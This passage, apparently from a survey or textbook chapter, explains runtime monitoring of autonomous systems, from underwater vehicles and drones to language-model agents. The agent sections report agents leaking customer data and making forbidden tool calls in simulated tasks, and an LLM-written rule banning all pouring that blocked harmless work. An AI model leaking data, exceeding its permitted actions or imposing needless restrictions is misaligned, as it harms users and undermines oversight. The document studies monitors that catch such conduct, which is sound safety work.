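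A crash rate also leaves out the kind of harm that the power cut caused. If a patient's condition worsens because a robotaxi delays an ambulance by 40 minutes, no crash has occurred. To include such harm, a city would need records of how often and for how long robotaxis delay emergency vehicles, and the same records for human drivers, who also block roads. The total would also depend on rare days when many cars stop together, and a long record of ordinary driving reveals little about those days. Waymo's record also does not apply to other companies, whose cars use different software and fallbacks.

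## Watching whether the assumptions still hold: an underwater vehicle following a pipeline

Waymo's cars could rely on remote assistants until a power cut led too many cars to request help at once. The guarantees in earlier sections depend on similar assumptions, such as a limit on gust strength or an accurate terrain map. These assumptions can fail during a run, and the proofs provide no way to detect it. A runtime monitor can estimate whether each assumption still holds as the system runs.

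In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose such monitors for an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the ocean floor. The vehicle must follow the pipe at the constant distance that gives the best sonar images. It must also keep a set distance from any obstacle it meets, without losing the pipe.

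### Six assumptions behind one proof

The vehicle has three learned components. The first detects obstacles in images from a forward-looking sonar and estimates their distance and size. The second uses a side-looking sonar to estimate the distance and direction of the pipe. The third, a neural network, turns these estimates into commands.

The team modelled the vehicle and its surroundings, then used the verification tool Verisig to check that the model meets the mission's requirements from a set of starting states. The network that locates the pipe was too complex to include, so they assumed its errors stay within a fixed bound. The proof also depends on other assumptions, some of which matter only at certain times.

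| Assumption | When it matters |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's true state is among the starting states the proof covers | Always |
| The vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts | Always |
| Errors in the pipe's distance and direction stay within their bound | Always |
| The detector misses no obstacle | When it reports no obstacle |
| The detector reports no obstacle that is not there | When it reports an obstacle |
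| Errors in the obstacle's distance stay within their bound | When it reports an obstacle |

The printed formula swaps the conditions for missed and false obstacles, which contradicts the paper's explanation. A strong current could break the assumption about commands, and dust in the water could break several assumptions about sonar.

The probability that all the relevant assumptions hold is a lower bound on the probability that the vehicle is safe, because the vehicle may stay safe even after an assumption fails. For example, a large error in an obstacle's distance does no harm if the vehicle passes far from it. The paper sets out a plan and reports no results. In two later case studies, monitors combined in this way gave confidence figures closer to the true frequencies than the separate monitors did, and successfully predicted safety violations.

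A broken assumption can also ruin a mission without endangering anyone. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification*. A planner may guarantee that a drone completes its search if certain assumptions hold. If one fails, the guarantee no longer applies, but the operator may still believe that the search succeeded. In one of their missions, a search and rescue flight, each photograph must cover its whole area. While the camera takes a picture, the monitor checks that the drone is close to its planned position and tilted by no more than 3 degrees. Without that check, rescuers might rule out a place that the camera never fully covered.

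### Combining the monitors' confidence

Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.95. If they are independent, both hold with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If the designer does not know how they are related, Boole's inequality gives a lower bound. Each fails with probability 0.05, so at least one fails with probability at most 0.10, and both hold with probability at least 0.90. The probability that both hold is at most 0.95, which occurs if the two always fail together.

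The same calculation for the vehicle shows why it helps to leave out assumptions that do not currently matter.

| Assumptions that must hold, each with probability 95% | Combined, if independent | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (no obstacle reported) | 81.5% | 80% |
| 5 (obstacle reported) | 77.4% | 75% |
| All 6 | 73.5% | 70% |

Independence between assumptions is often doubtful, because one blurred sonar image can make the detector miss an obstacle, report a false one or get its distance wrong. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose a single probability model for all the assumptions about one component. They expect assumptions about different components to be independent in many cases, but both sonars operate in the same water, so dust could degrade them together.

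The combined figure is reliable only if the individual monitors are calibrated. A monitor is calibrated if the assumption holds about 95% of the time when the monitor reports 95%, and likewise for every other figure. Neural networks often report higher confidence than their accuracy justifies. Designers can correct this using recorded cases with known outcomes, much as conformal prediction sets a margin from past errors, but the correction may not work in water that differs from the water in the recordings.

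Combining the probabilities from two calibrated monitors can give a misleading result. Suppose the monitor for the vehicle's response to commands reports 95% at 1,000 moments, and its assumption fails at 50 of them, all in a strong current. The pipe monitor reports 95% at only 60 of those moments, including the 50 failures, and its assumption holds at 57 of the 60. Both monitors are calibrated, but the two assumptions hold together at no more than 10 of the 60 moments, or 17%. The 90% bound requires both probabilities to be based on the same evidence. Here, the first monitor would have to report a lower probability whenever the current is strong.

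### Estimating a state that no sensor shows

The assumption about obstacle distance compares the detector's estimate with the true distance, which the vehicle cannot observe. A monitor can handle this by keeping a belief state, as ACAS X does. After each observation, it updates the probabilities in three steps, a procedure called filtering:

1. Use the model to work out how likely each state is after the latest movement.
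2. Multiply each probability by the chance that the state would produce the new observation.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

In *Runtime verification for stochastic systems*, Wilcox (2010) used belief states to monitor safety requirements in systems whose hardware can fail, and tested the method on a model of a car component.

*Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle may cross the runway. The vehicle starts to the right of the runway. In one version of the model, it then moves onto the runway with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays where it is. The aircraft's sensor reports that the vehicle is on the runway. The sensor gives this reading with probability 3/4 if the vehicle is there and 1/3 if it has not moved. The two cases have weights of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8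 and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so the probability that the vehicle is on the runway is (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/6) = 9/13, or about 69%.

The monitor then combines this belief with the risk in each state. The risk can be the chance that the safety property is already broken or that it will be broken within a stated number of steps. Engineers can calculate this from the model in advance. Suppose the aircraft has a 30% chance of a collision if the vehicle is on the runway and 2% if it is still on the right. The overall risk is 0.69 × 30% + 0.31 × 2%, or about 21%. If the threshold is 10%, the monitor raises an alarm and the aircraft should abort the landing.

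### When random events and free choices mix

The vehicle's driver may cross or wait, and the probability of each may be unknown. To be safe, a monitor should raise an alarm if any sequence of choices the driver could have made would put the risk above the threshold.

The task is easy if the model contains only choices, because the monitor can keep a list of the states that fit the observations. It is also easy if the model contains only random events, because one belief state is enough. When the model has both, different choices lead to different beliefs, and the monitor has to track many. It can discard a belief that is a weighted average of others, since its risk cannot exceed the highest of theirs, but too many may still remain.

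Junges and colleagues prove this with a family of models that have 2*n* + 1 states. Apart from the starting state, the states form *n* pairs. Each pair holds 1/*n* of the probability, and a choice determines which state of the pair receives it. This gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> different beliefs, none of which is an average of the others. A model with 41 states can therefore require more than a million beliefs after three observations.

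Dropping some of these beliefs or rounding small probabilities to zero can make the monitor underestimate the risk. In some models, any of these beliefs could become the most dangerous one after a particular series of later observations, so none is safe to drop. The error from rounding has no upper limit. In one example, the monitor rounds a 25% chance that the system is in a certain state to zero. The next observation is possible only from that state, so the monitor wrongly treats that observation as impossible.

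However, the question that the monitor needs to answer remains tractable: given the observations so far, could the risk exceed the threshold under any sequence of choices? The time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the number of observations. The method, which they call unrolling, searches for the most dangerous choices directly instead of listing beliefs:

1. Make one copy of the model for each observation.
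2. Whenever a run reaches a state that does not match the observation for that copy, send it back to the start.
3. From each state in the last copy, send the run to "failure" with a probability equal to that state's risk, and otherwise to "safe".
4. Use linear programming to find the highest probability of reaching "failure" that any choices can produce.

Returning mismatched runs to the start means that only runs that fit the observations count. Suppose 10% of runs match the observations and end in failure, 40% match and end safely, and 50% do not match. The mismatched runs restart until they match, so the final probability of failure is 10 / (10 + 40) = 20%. Checking whether any risk is possible at all, which corresponds to a threshold of zero, is even easier.

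Unrolling needs more memory as the run gets longer, because each observation adds another copy. The researchers tested both methods on simulated runs, allowing one second per observation. They tried unrolling with an exact solver and with a faster approximate one. The table shows how many of 50 runs each method completed within the time limit over 500 observations.

| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling, exact | Unrolling, faster |
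|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, sensor with changing internal state | 41,820 | 0 | 11 | 50 |
| Robot that must recharge | 45,073 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Robot avoiding another on a small grid | 2,161 | 1 | 49 | 35 |

The number of states does not determine which method works. Filtering fails on the smallest model because many states fit the same observations, but it works on the recharging robot because the choices hardly affect the belief. The faster solver struggled when the observed sequence was very unlikely.

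Both methods assume that their model is correct. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) continues this work with models learned from data. *Runtime Assurance and Enforcement*, an overview of Junges's research, also lists monitors that treat the system as a black box.

### Where to set the alarm

Lowering the threshold causes more false alarms but fewer missed ones. The delay before an alarm also matters, because a late warning may be useless.

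Suppose a monitor scores the blur in each sonar image once a second. In clear water the scores are normally distributed, and in murky water they average two standard deviations higher with the same spread. The crew needs an alarm within three seconds of entering murky water. If the readings are independent, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the clear-water average | False alarms per hour in clear water | Average wait for an alarm in murky water | Chance of no alarm within 3 seconds |
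|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 571 | 1.2 s | 0.4% |
| 2 | 82 | 2 s | 12.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 6.3 s | 60% |

In murky water, every threshold in the table eventually produces an alarm, so an alarm counts as missed only if it comes too late for the response. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, a single reading is wrong 16% of the time in either kind of water. Averaging four readings cuts this to 2.3%, but each result then takes four seconds. Averaging helps less if something such as a dirty sensor affects all four readings.

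Costs can guide the choice of threshold. If abandoning a survey costs £20,000 and losing the vehicle costs £1 million, abandoning is worthwhile when the chance of loss is above 2%. But with four assumptions monitored at 95% confidence each, the combined guarantee that all four hold is only 80%. If the crew treated the remaining 20% as the chance of loss, they would never finish a survey. Lowering that bound to 2% would require 99.5% confidence in each assumption. Calibration then matters, because if each monitor reports 99.5% when the true figure is 98%, the chance that an assumption has failed could be 8%, four times the threshold.

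The vehicle also needs enough room to respond after an alarm. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Schirmer (2026) simulated cargo drones that had to end their flight as soon as a monitor detected that they had crossed a virtual boundary. One, a gyrocopter, cut its power and descended with its rotor spinning freely. In a strong tailwind it sometimes landed outside its 1,200-metre buffer beyond the boundary. Two fixed-wing aircraft with parachutes stayed inside a 400-metre buffer. The monitor detected the crossings correctly, but the gyrocopter's buffer was based on an underestimate of the wind's effect. The operator could enlarge the buffer, so that the alarm comes earlier, or forbid flights in such wind.

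### Writing a property that a monitor can check

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center, where Schirmer works, write many of these properties in special-purpose languages, and a program turns the specification into a monitor. Schirmer groups the properties by the part of the operation they describe, extending the levels that aviation standards use for parts, systems and whole aircraft.

| Level | Example of a property |
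|---|---|
| Item | The lidar gives at least one valid measurement every second |
| System | The measured acceleration over one second matches the change in speed |
| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches waypoint A before waypoint B |
| Operation | There is always an emergency landing site within one kilometre |

Monitors cannot check every well-defined property. For example, no finite record can show whether the vehicle meets the requirement "whenever the vehicle loses the pipe, it eventually finds it again". If it has lost the pipe, it might still find it later, and if it has found the pipe, it might later lose it for good. If the requirement instead gives the vehicle 30 seconds to find the pipe, a monitor can report a violation when the time runs out, though it still cannot confirm that the vehicle will always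 succeed.

Schirmer tested a deadline of this kind on a drone that had to visit ten waypoints, coming within 5 metres of each and taking no more than 30 seconds between them. After joining its planned path, the drone stayed within 10 metres of it until turning for home, but the progress monitor detected that the drone reached one waypoint too late and never came close enough to the last. A monitor that checked only the distance from the path would have missed both problems.

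The specification language also affects whether a monitor can run for a long time on a small computer. RTLola, the language used in these tests, treats sensor readings as streams of numbers and calculates statistics from them. A tool can work out in advance how much memory a specification needs. An average over a time window needs little memory, because the monitor can store a sum and a count for each part of the window and combine them, whereas a median generally requires all the readings to be stored. Schirmer notes that no single language covers every type of property, that most of the tools are still academic and that engineers have to learn the languages.

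A specification can also contain mistakes. In one of Schirmer's examples, a monitor can order an aircraft to brake during take-off, release a parachute in flight or climb away from a bad landing, but it must never order two of these at once. His tool checks this before the flight, assuming for instance that the aircraft only tries to land inside its permitted area. The tool found critical errors in existing aviation specifications that nobody had noticed. The monitor can also check the assumptions in flight and run the checks that need more computation only if an assumption fails.

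### Checking a learned detector against another sensor

Assumptions about learned perception are especially hard to monitor because checking them requires knowing the true state of the surroundings, which is what the detector is supposed to estimate. Ruchkin and colleagues plan to calibrate the network's reported confidence. Schirmer instead compares the network's output with that of a simpler program that uses a different sensor.

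In his flight test, a drone looked for people, represented by mannequins, near its landing site. A learned detector processed camera images about three times a second and drew boxes around any people it found. A conventional program looked for objects in lidar images about 20 times a second. The monitor accepted a box only if it contained an object that the lidar program had found within the last 200 milliseconds. In the examples from the flight, the monitor confirmed two real detections and rejected a false one.

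The conversion between lidar and camera positions was accurate only within a certain range of altitudes, so the check depends on an assumption of its own, which the drone's altimeter can easily monitor. A more serious limitation is that the monitor examines only the boxes that the detector draws, so it cannot catch a person the detector misses. For a drone about to land, a missed person is far more dangerous than a false detection. To catch such errors, the monitor would also have to raise an alarm whenever the lidar finds an object without a matching box. It would then raise alarms for crates and bushes as well as people, and the operator would again have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

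## Software agents built on language models: forecasting a violation

The underwater vehicle's monitors check a proof that rests on a model of how the vehicle moves. Nobody can write such a model for a software agent built on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The agent receives a task in plain words. It then chooses one action at a time, such as reading a file or sending an email, and sees the result before choosing the next.

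No equations of motion give the probability of a language-model agent's next action. An engineer cannot list the agent's possible states either, because its state includes everything it has read so far and everything in the files and accounts it can reach. Many of its actions are also irreversible. For example, a sent email cannot be taken back, and a payment may not be recoverable.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. It searches the customer records, reads emails that contain personal details, saves them to a working file and emails the result through an outside service. Each step looks reasonable, but the message includes the raw customer data.

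A check that runs before each action cannot enforce every rule, because some actions cannot be undone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that such a check can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, but not the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. If the check allows a payment and no confirmation comes, it cannot reverse the payment. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a run in which the confirmation would have come.

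Software agents are in one respect easier to keep safe than vehicles, because a payment or an email can usually wait until someone has checked it, while a drone flying towards a closed zone has to brake in time.

### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, replace the missing model with one learned from the agent's own behaviour. (An earlier version called the system Pro²Guard.) They use a Markov chain, which is an MDP without choices: each state leads to the next with fixed probabilities, and these already include the agent's habits. The method has five steps:

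1. An expert writes yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as "Is the stove on?" and "Is the agent in the kitchen?" The answers together form an abstract state.
2. The expert marks the unsafe states and rules out impossible states and transitions.
3. The team records many runs and counts how often each state follows each other state. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step 31 times, so that transition gets a probability of 17%.
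4. A program computes the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state from each state.
5. During a run, the monitor works out the current abstract state after each step and intervenes if the risk from there is above a threshold.

In step 3, the method also adds a small constant to the count of every permitted transition, so that transitions missing from the recordings do not get a probability of zero. The monitor can intervene by stopping the run, asking the user, carrying out a preset action, or telling the language model about the risk and having it reconsider.

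### What a lower threshold costs

A chain with three states shows the trade-off. Suppose an agent works for five steps and is in one of three states: "routine", "holding" (it has customer data) or "leaked". At each step, it has a 10% probability of moving from "routine" to "holding", or from "holding" to "leaked". It never returns to "routine".

An agent that holds the data with *k* steps left leaks it with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. This probability is 34% with four steps left, 27% with three, 19% with two and 10% with one. At the start of a run the risk is 8.1%, so about 81 of every 1,000 unmonitored runs end in a leak. The table shows what happens if the monitor stops a run as soon as the risk exceeds the threshold.

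| Threshold | Runs stopped, out of 1,000 | Leaks prevented | Good runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 34 | 66 |
| 20% | 190 | 59 | 131 |
| 15% | 271 | 74 | 197 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 81 | 919 |

With a threshold of 5%, the monitor stops every run before it begins. This prevents seven more leaks than a threshold of 15%, but also stops 722 more good runs.

If the monitor could recognise a leaking email when the agent proposes it, it could hold that email and prevent all 81 leaks without interrupting any good run. A forecast is therefore most useful when no check can recognise the harmful action, or when stopping at the last moment would leave the work half-finished and dangerous.

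Designers can set the threshold from data instead of guessing. *Learn then Bet* (2026) calibrates its monitor for coding agents on separate recorded runs to limit how often the monitor interrupts a run that needed no help. In a test that measured wasted effort rather than harm, it reports a false-alarm rate of 13.6% and a 34% reduction in the text that the model had to process.

### Forecasts in simulated kitchens and cars

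Wang and Wei tested their forecasting monitor on a simulated household robot directed by a language model, with tasks that could go wrong, such as putting a fork in a microwave. The monitor either stopped the run or had the model reconsider. They compared it with *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), a system of rules that people write in advance.

| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
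|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Written rules (AgentSpec) | 19.8% | 59.4% |
| Forecast, stop above 70% risk | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Forecast, stop above 50% risk | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Forecast, stop at a threshold between 10% and 50% risk | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Forecast, stop above 10% risk | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Forecast, reconsider above 10% risk | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The written rules halved the share of unsafe runs without losing any completed tasks. Stopping runs when the forecast risk reached 50% did worse than the rules on both measures. Stopping runs was safer than the rules only at the monitor's two strictest settings, which eliminated about two-thirds and more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. Having the model reconsider was a better compromise, since it removed 65% of the unsafe runs and kept 80% of the completed tasks. A run could count as both completed and unsafe, so some of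 the lost completions were unsafe runs.

The monitor added less than 50 milliseconds per decision for the household robot and about 100 milliseconds for a simulated car. In seven driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, it always warned beforehand. The loosest threshold raised no false alarms and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds of warning, though 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful to a car. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds. At the strictest one tested, the monitor warned at least as early in every scenario as REDriver, an older monitor for driving.

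None of these tests involved files or money. An earlier version of the paper left out assistants that handle email and banking, on the grounds that benchmarks for them contain little randomness, which makes prediction easier.

### Forecasting a data leak

Dhodapkar and Pishori tried a similar method on office work. Their abstract state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". They estimated a separate chain for each kind of task from recorded runs of an agent using Claude Sonnet in a simulated office.

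| Kind of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5% at every risk level.

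On 72 runs set aside for testing, the monitor detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps ahead, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A second language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

The comparison does not account for the kind of task. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, regardless of the agent's behaviour, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 other runs (12%). The test therefore gives no evidence that the chain detects violations better than the kind of task alone does. Unlike the kind of task, though, the chain also gives an estimate of when the violation will come.

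Forecasting a violation earlier does not always help. If an email can wait for a check, one step of warning is enough, and an earlier alarm stops more runs that would have been safe. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 recorded runs, marks the first sign of risk and the step that triggers the harm, and scores monitors on whether they intervene between those points.

Dhodapkar and Pishori also find that every agent eventually commits a violation if it runs forever without supervision. This follows because their chain has no state for a finished task. They note that real agents finish and stop.

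### Rules that people write

An AgentSpec rule names an event, a condition to check and a response. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son. A new colleague might also be called Bob, so the rule activates before any transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The rule is human-readable and needs no probabilities.

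In tests by Wang and colleagues, such rules stopped the household robot from carrying out any hazardous instruction, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and a run lasted about 10 seconds for the robot and 25 seconds for a coding agent. The rules flagged 333 programs that the coding agent tried to run. The researchers examined them, judged 58 (about one in six) harmless, and let those run.

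The same system let 19.8% of household runs become unsafe in Wang and Wei's comparison. One likely reason is that the first team wrote its rules from detailed descriptions of the hazards in its own test, and rules protect only against hazards their writers thought of.

Having a language model write the rules saves work, but the rules miss some hazards and block some safe actions. OpenAI's o1 wrote household rules that were right 95.6% of the time when they intervened but missed 29% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

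People make similar mistakes. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a rule that ended very long agent runs, presumably because they looked like failures. Records from actual use showed that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, and the developers switched the rule off.

Accurate rules can help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an airline-booking agent whose tools carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The tool returns no error, so the agent treats the request as successful. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any error message.

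Four added checks read the database before each change and either allow the change or refuse it with a reason. With the inexpensive model GPT-4o mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With the stronger GPT-5.2, it rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this experiment was not repeated. A refusal helps here because it prevents a mistake that would have spoiled the task and lets the agent try something else. The agent cannot do that if the whole run is stopped, as it was by the strict forecasting monitor.

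The four checks were far from equally good. One was right all 161 times it intervened, and another only 5% of the time.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for simulated customer service in retail, airlines and telecoms. They used Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, to prove that the program enforcing the rules allows a tool call only when the rules permit it. A rule can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent looked up a booking before cancelling it. If a needed fact is missing, the program refuses the call. In Reddy and colleagues' system, by contrast, the call goes ahead if a check crashes.

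Sankar and colleagues tested five models of different sizes. Without the rules, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a customer's records, and with the rules they carried out none. The agents completed an average of 72.7% of tasks without the rules. With the rules, they completed 68.9% if told only that a call had not gone through, and 70.9% if also told which rule it had broken. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% is not significant.

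The proof covers only what the rules express. A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy still found violations in 6.5% of them, down from 9.7%, although such a judge also makes mistakes. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines rules with a model's judgment. Fixed checks cover facts that a program can read, and a separate model estimates a probability that must pass a threshold before the call goes ahead.

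### Where the learned chain can go wrong

The abstract state may omit details that determine whether an action is harmful. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor records that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not what the email said. An agent that removed every name gets the same label as one that attached the whole file, so some of the violations in their data may have been harmless.

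Combining data from different situations can also distort the probabilities. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all kinds of task, the second-lowest risk level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with only 30% for the "critical" level. The lower level looked more dangerous because it occurred mostly in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation.

A Markov chain also assumes that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. This did not hold in the recorded runs, where predictions of the next risk level were right 75% of the time from the present level alone and 84% of the time from the last three. Yet a monitor that used the last two levels detected exactly as many violations as the simpler one, as one would expect if the forecasts depend mostly on the kind of task. *DreamGuard* (2026) replaces the chain with a neural network that summarises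 the whole run so far and then passes, holds or blocks the next action. The designer no longer has to choose the questions, but can no longer read the state that led to an alarm.

Rare harms appear in few samples, so estimates of their probability are imprecise. Two violations in 67 debugging runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%. If an event never occurred in the samples, its estimated probability depends mostly on the constant added to each count. Suppose an agent opened a payroll folder 20 times without a leak, and four next states are possible. With a constant of 1, the estimated chance of a leak at the next step is 1/24, or 4.2%. With a constant of 0.1, it is 0.5%. A monitor with a 2% threshold would intervene with the first constant but not the second.

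Wang and Wei give a rule for how much data is enough. In their example, which has ten states, they would need about 1,087 recorded steps from a single state to estimate a risk to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. Even with that much data, the estimate would be too coarse to distinguish a harm that happens once in a thousand runs from one that never happens. Their driving tests did not aim to meet this standard. Their monitor also uses single estimates, unlike the robust shields, which allow for every value in a confidence interval.

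The frequencies describe one agent at one time, and they can change when the agent gets a new language model or different instructions. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that Claude Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, had similar chances of moving from the second-lowest level to a violation, 11.9% and 11.6% per step. But they had only 19 runs with Haiku, too few to rule out a large difference. Their chain's predictions improved little after roughly 200 runs, so an operator might have to collect that many again after each update. *Your Agent Has a Genome* estimates a deployed agent's chain separately for March and April, which is one way to look for changes in the frequencies. A written rule about cancellations does not depend on how often the agent proposes them, and Sankar and colleagues could use the same rules for all five models.

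Intervening also changes what the agent does next. Dhodapkar and Pishori measured detection on recorded runs in which nobody intervened, so their 94.7% is the share of violations that would have set off an alarm, whether or not the alarm would have prevented them. Suppose two agents propose forbidden emails equally often in recorded runs, but when a monitor blocks the email, one gives up and the other tries again with a different tool. The recordings would not show this difference, because they contain no blocked emails.

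Ray proves that, for this reason, unmonitored runs are not in general enough to determine how much safety a monitor adds at a given cost. In a small model in which a blocked agent can try again, he computed the lowest expected cost of keeping the chance of an unsafe run at or below 5%. It was 0.55 for a monitor that remembered the whole run and 1.14 for the best fixed threshold.
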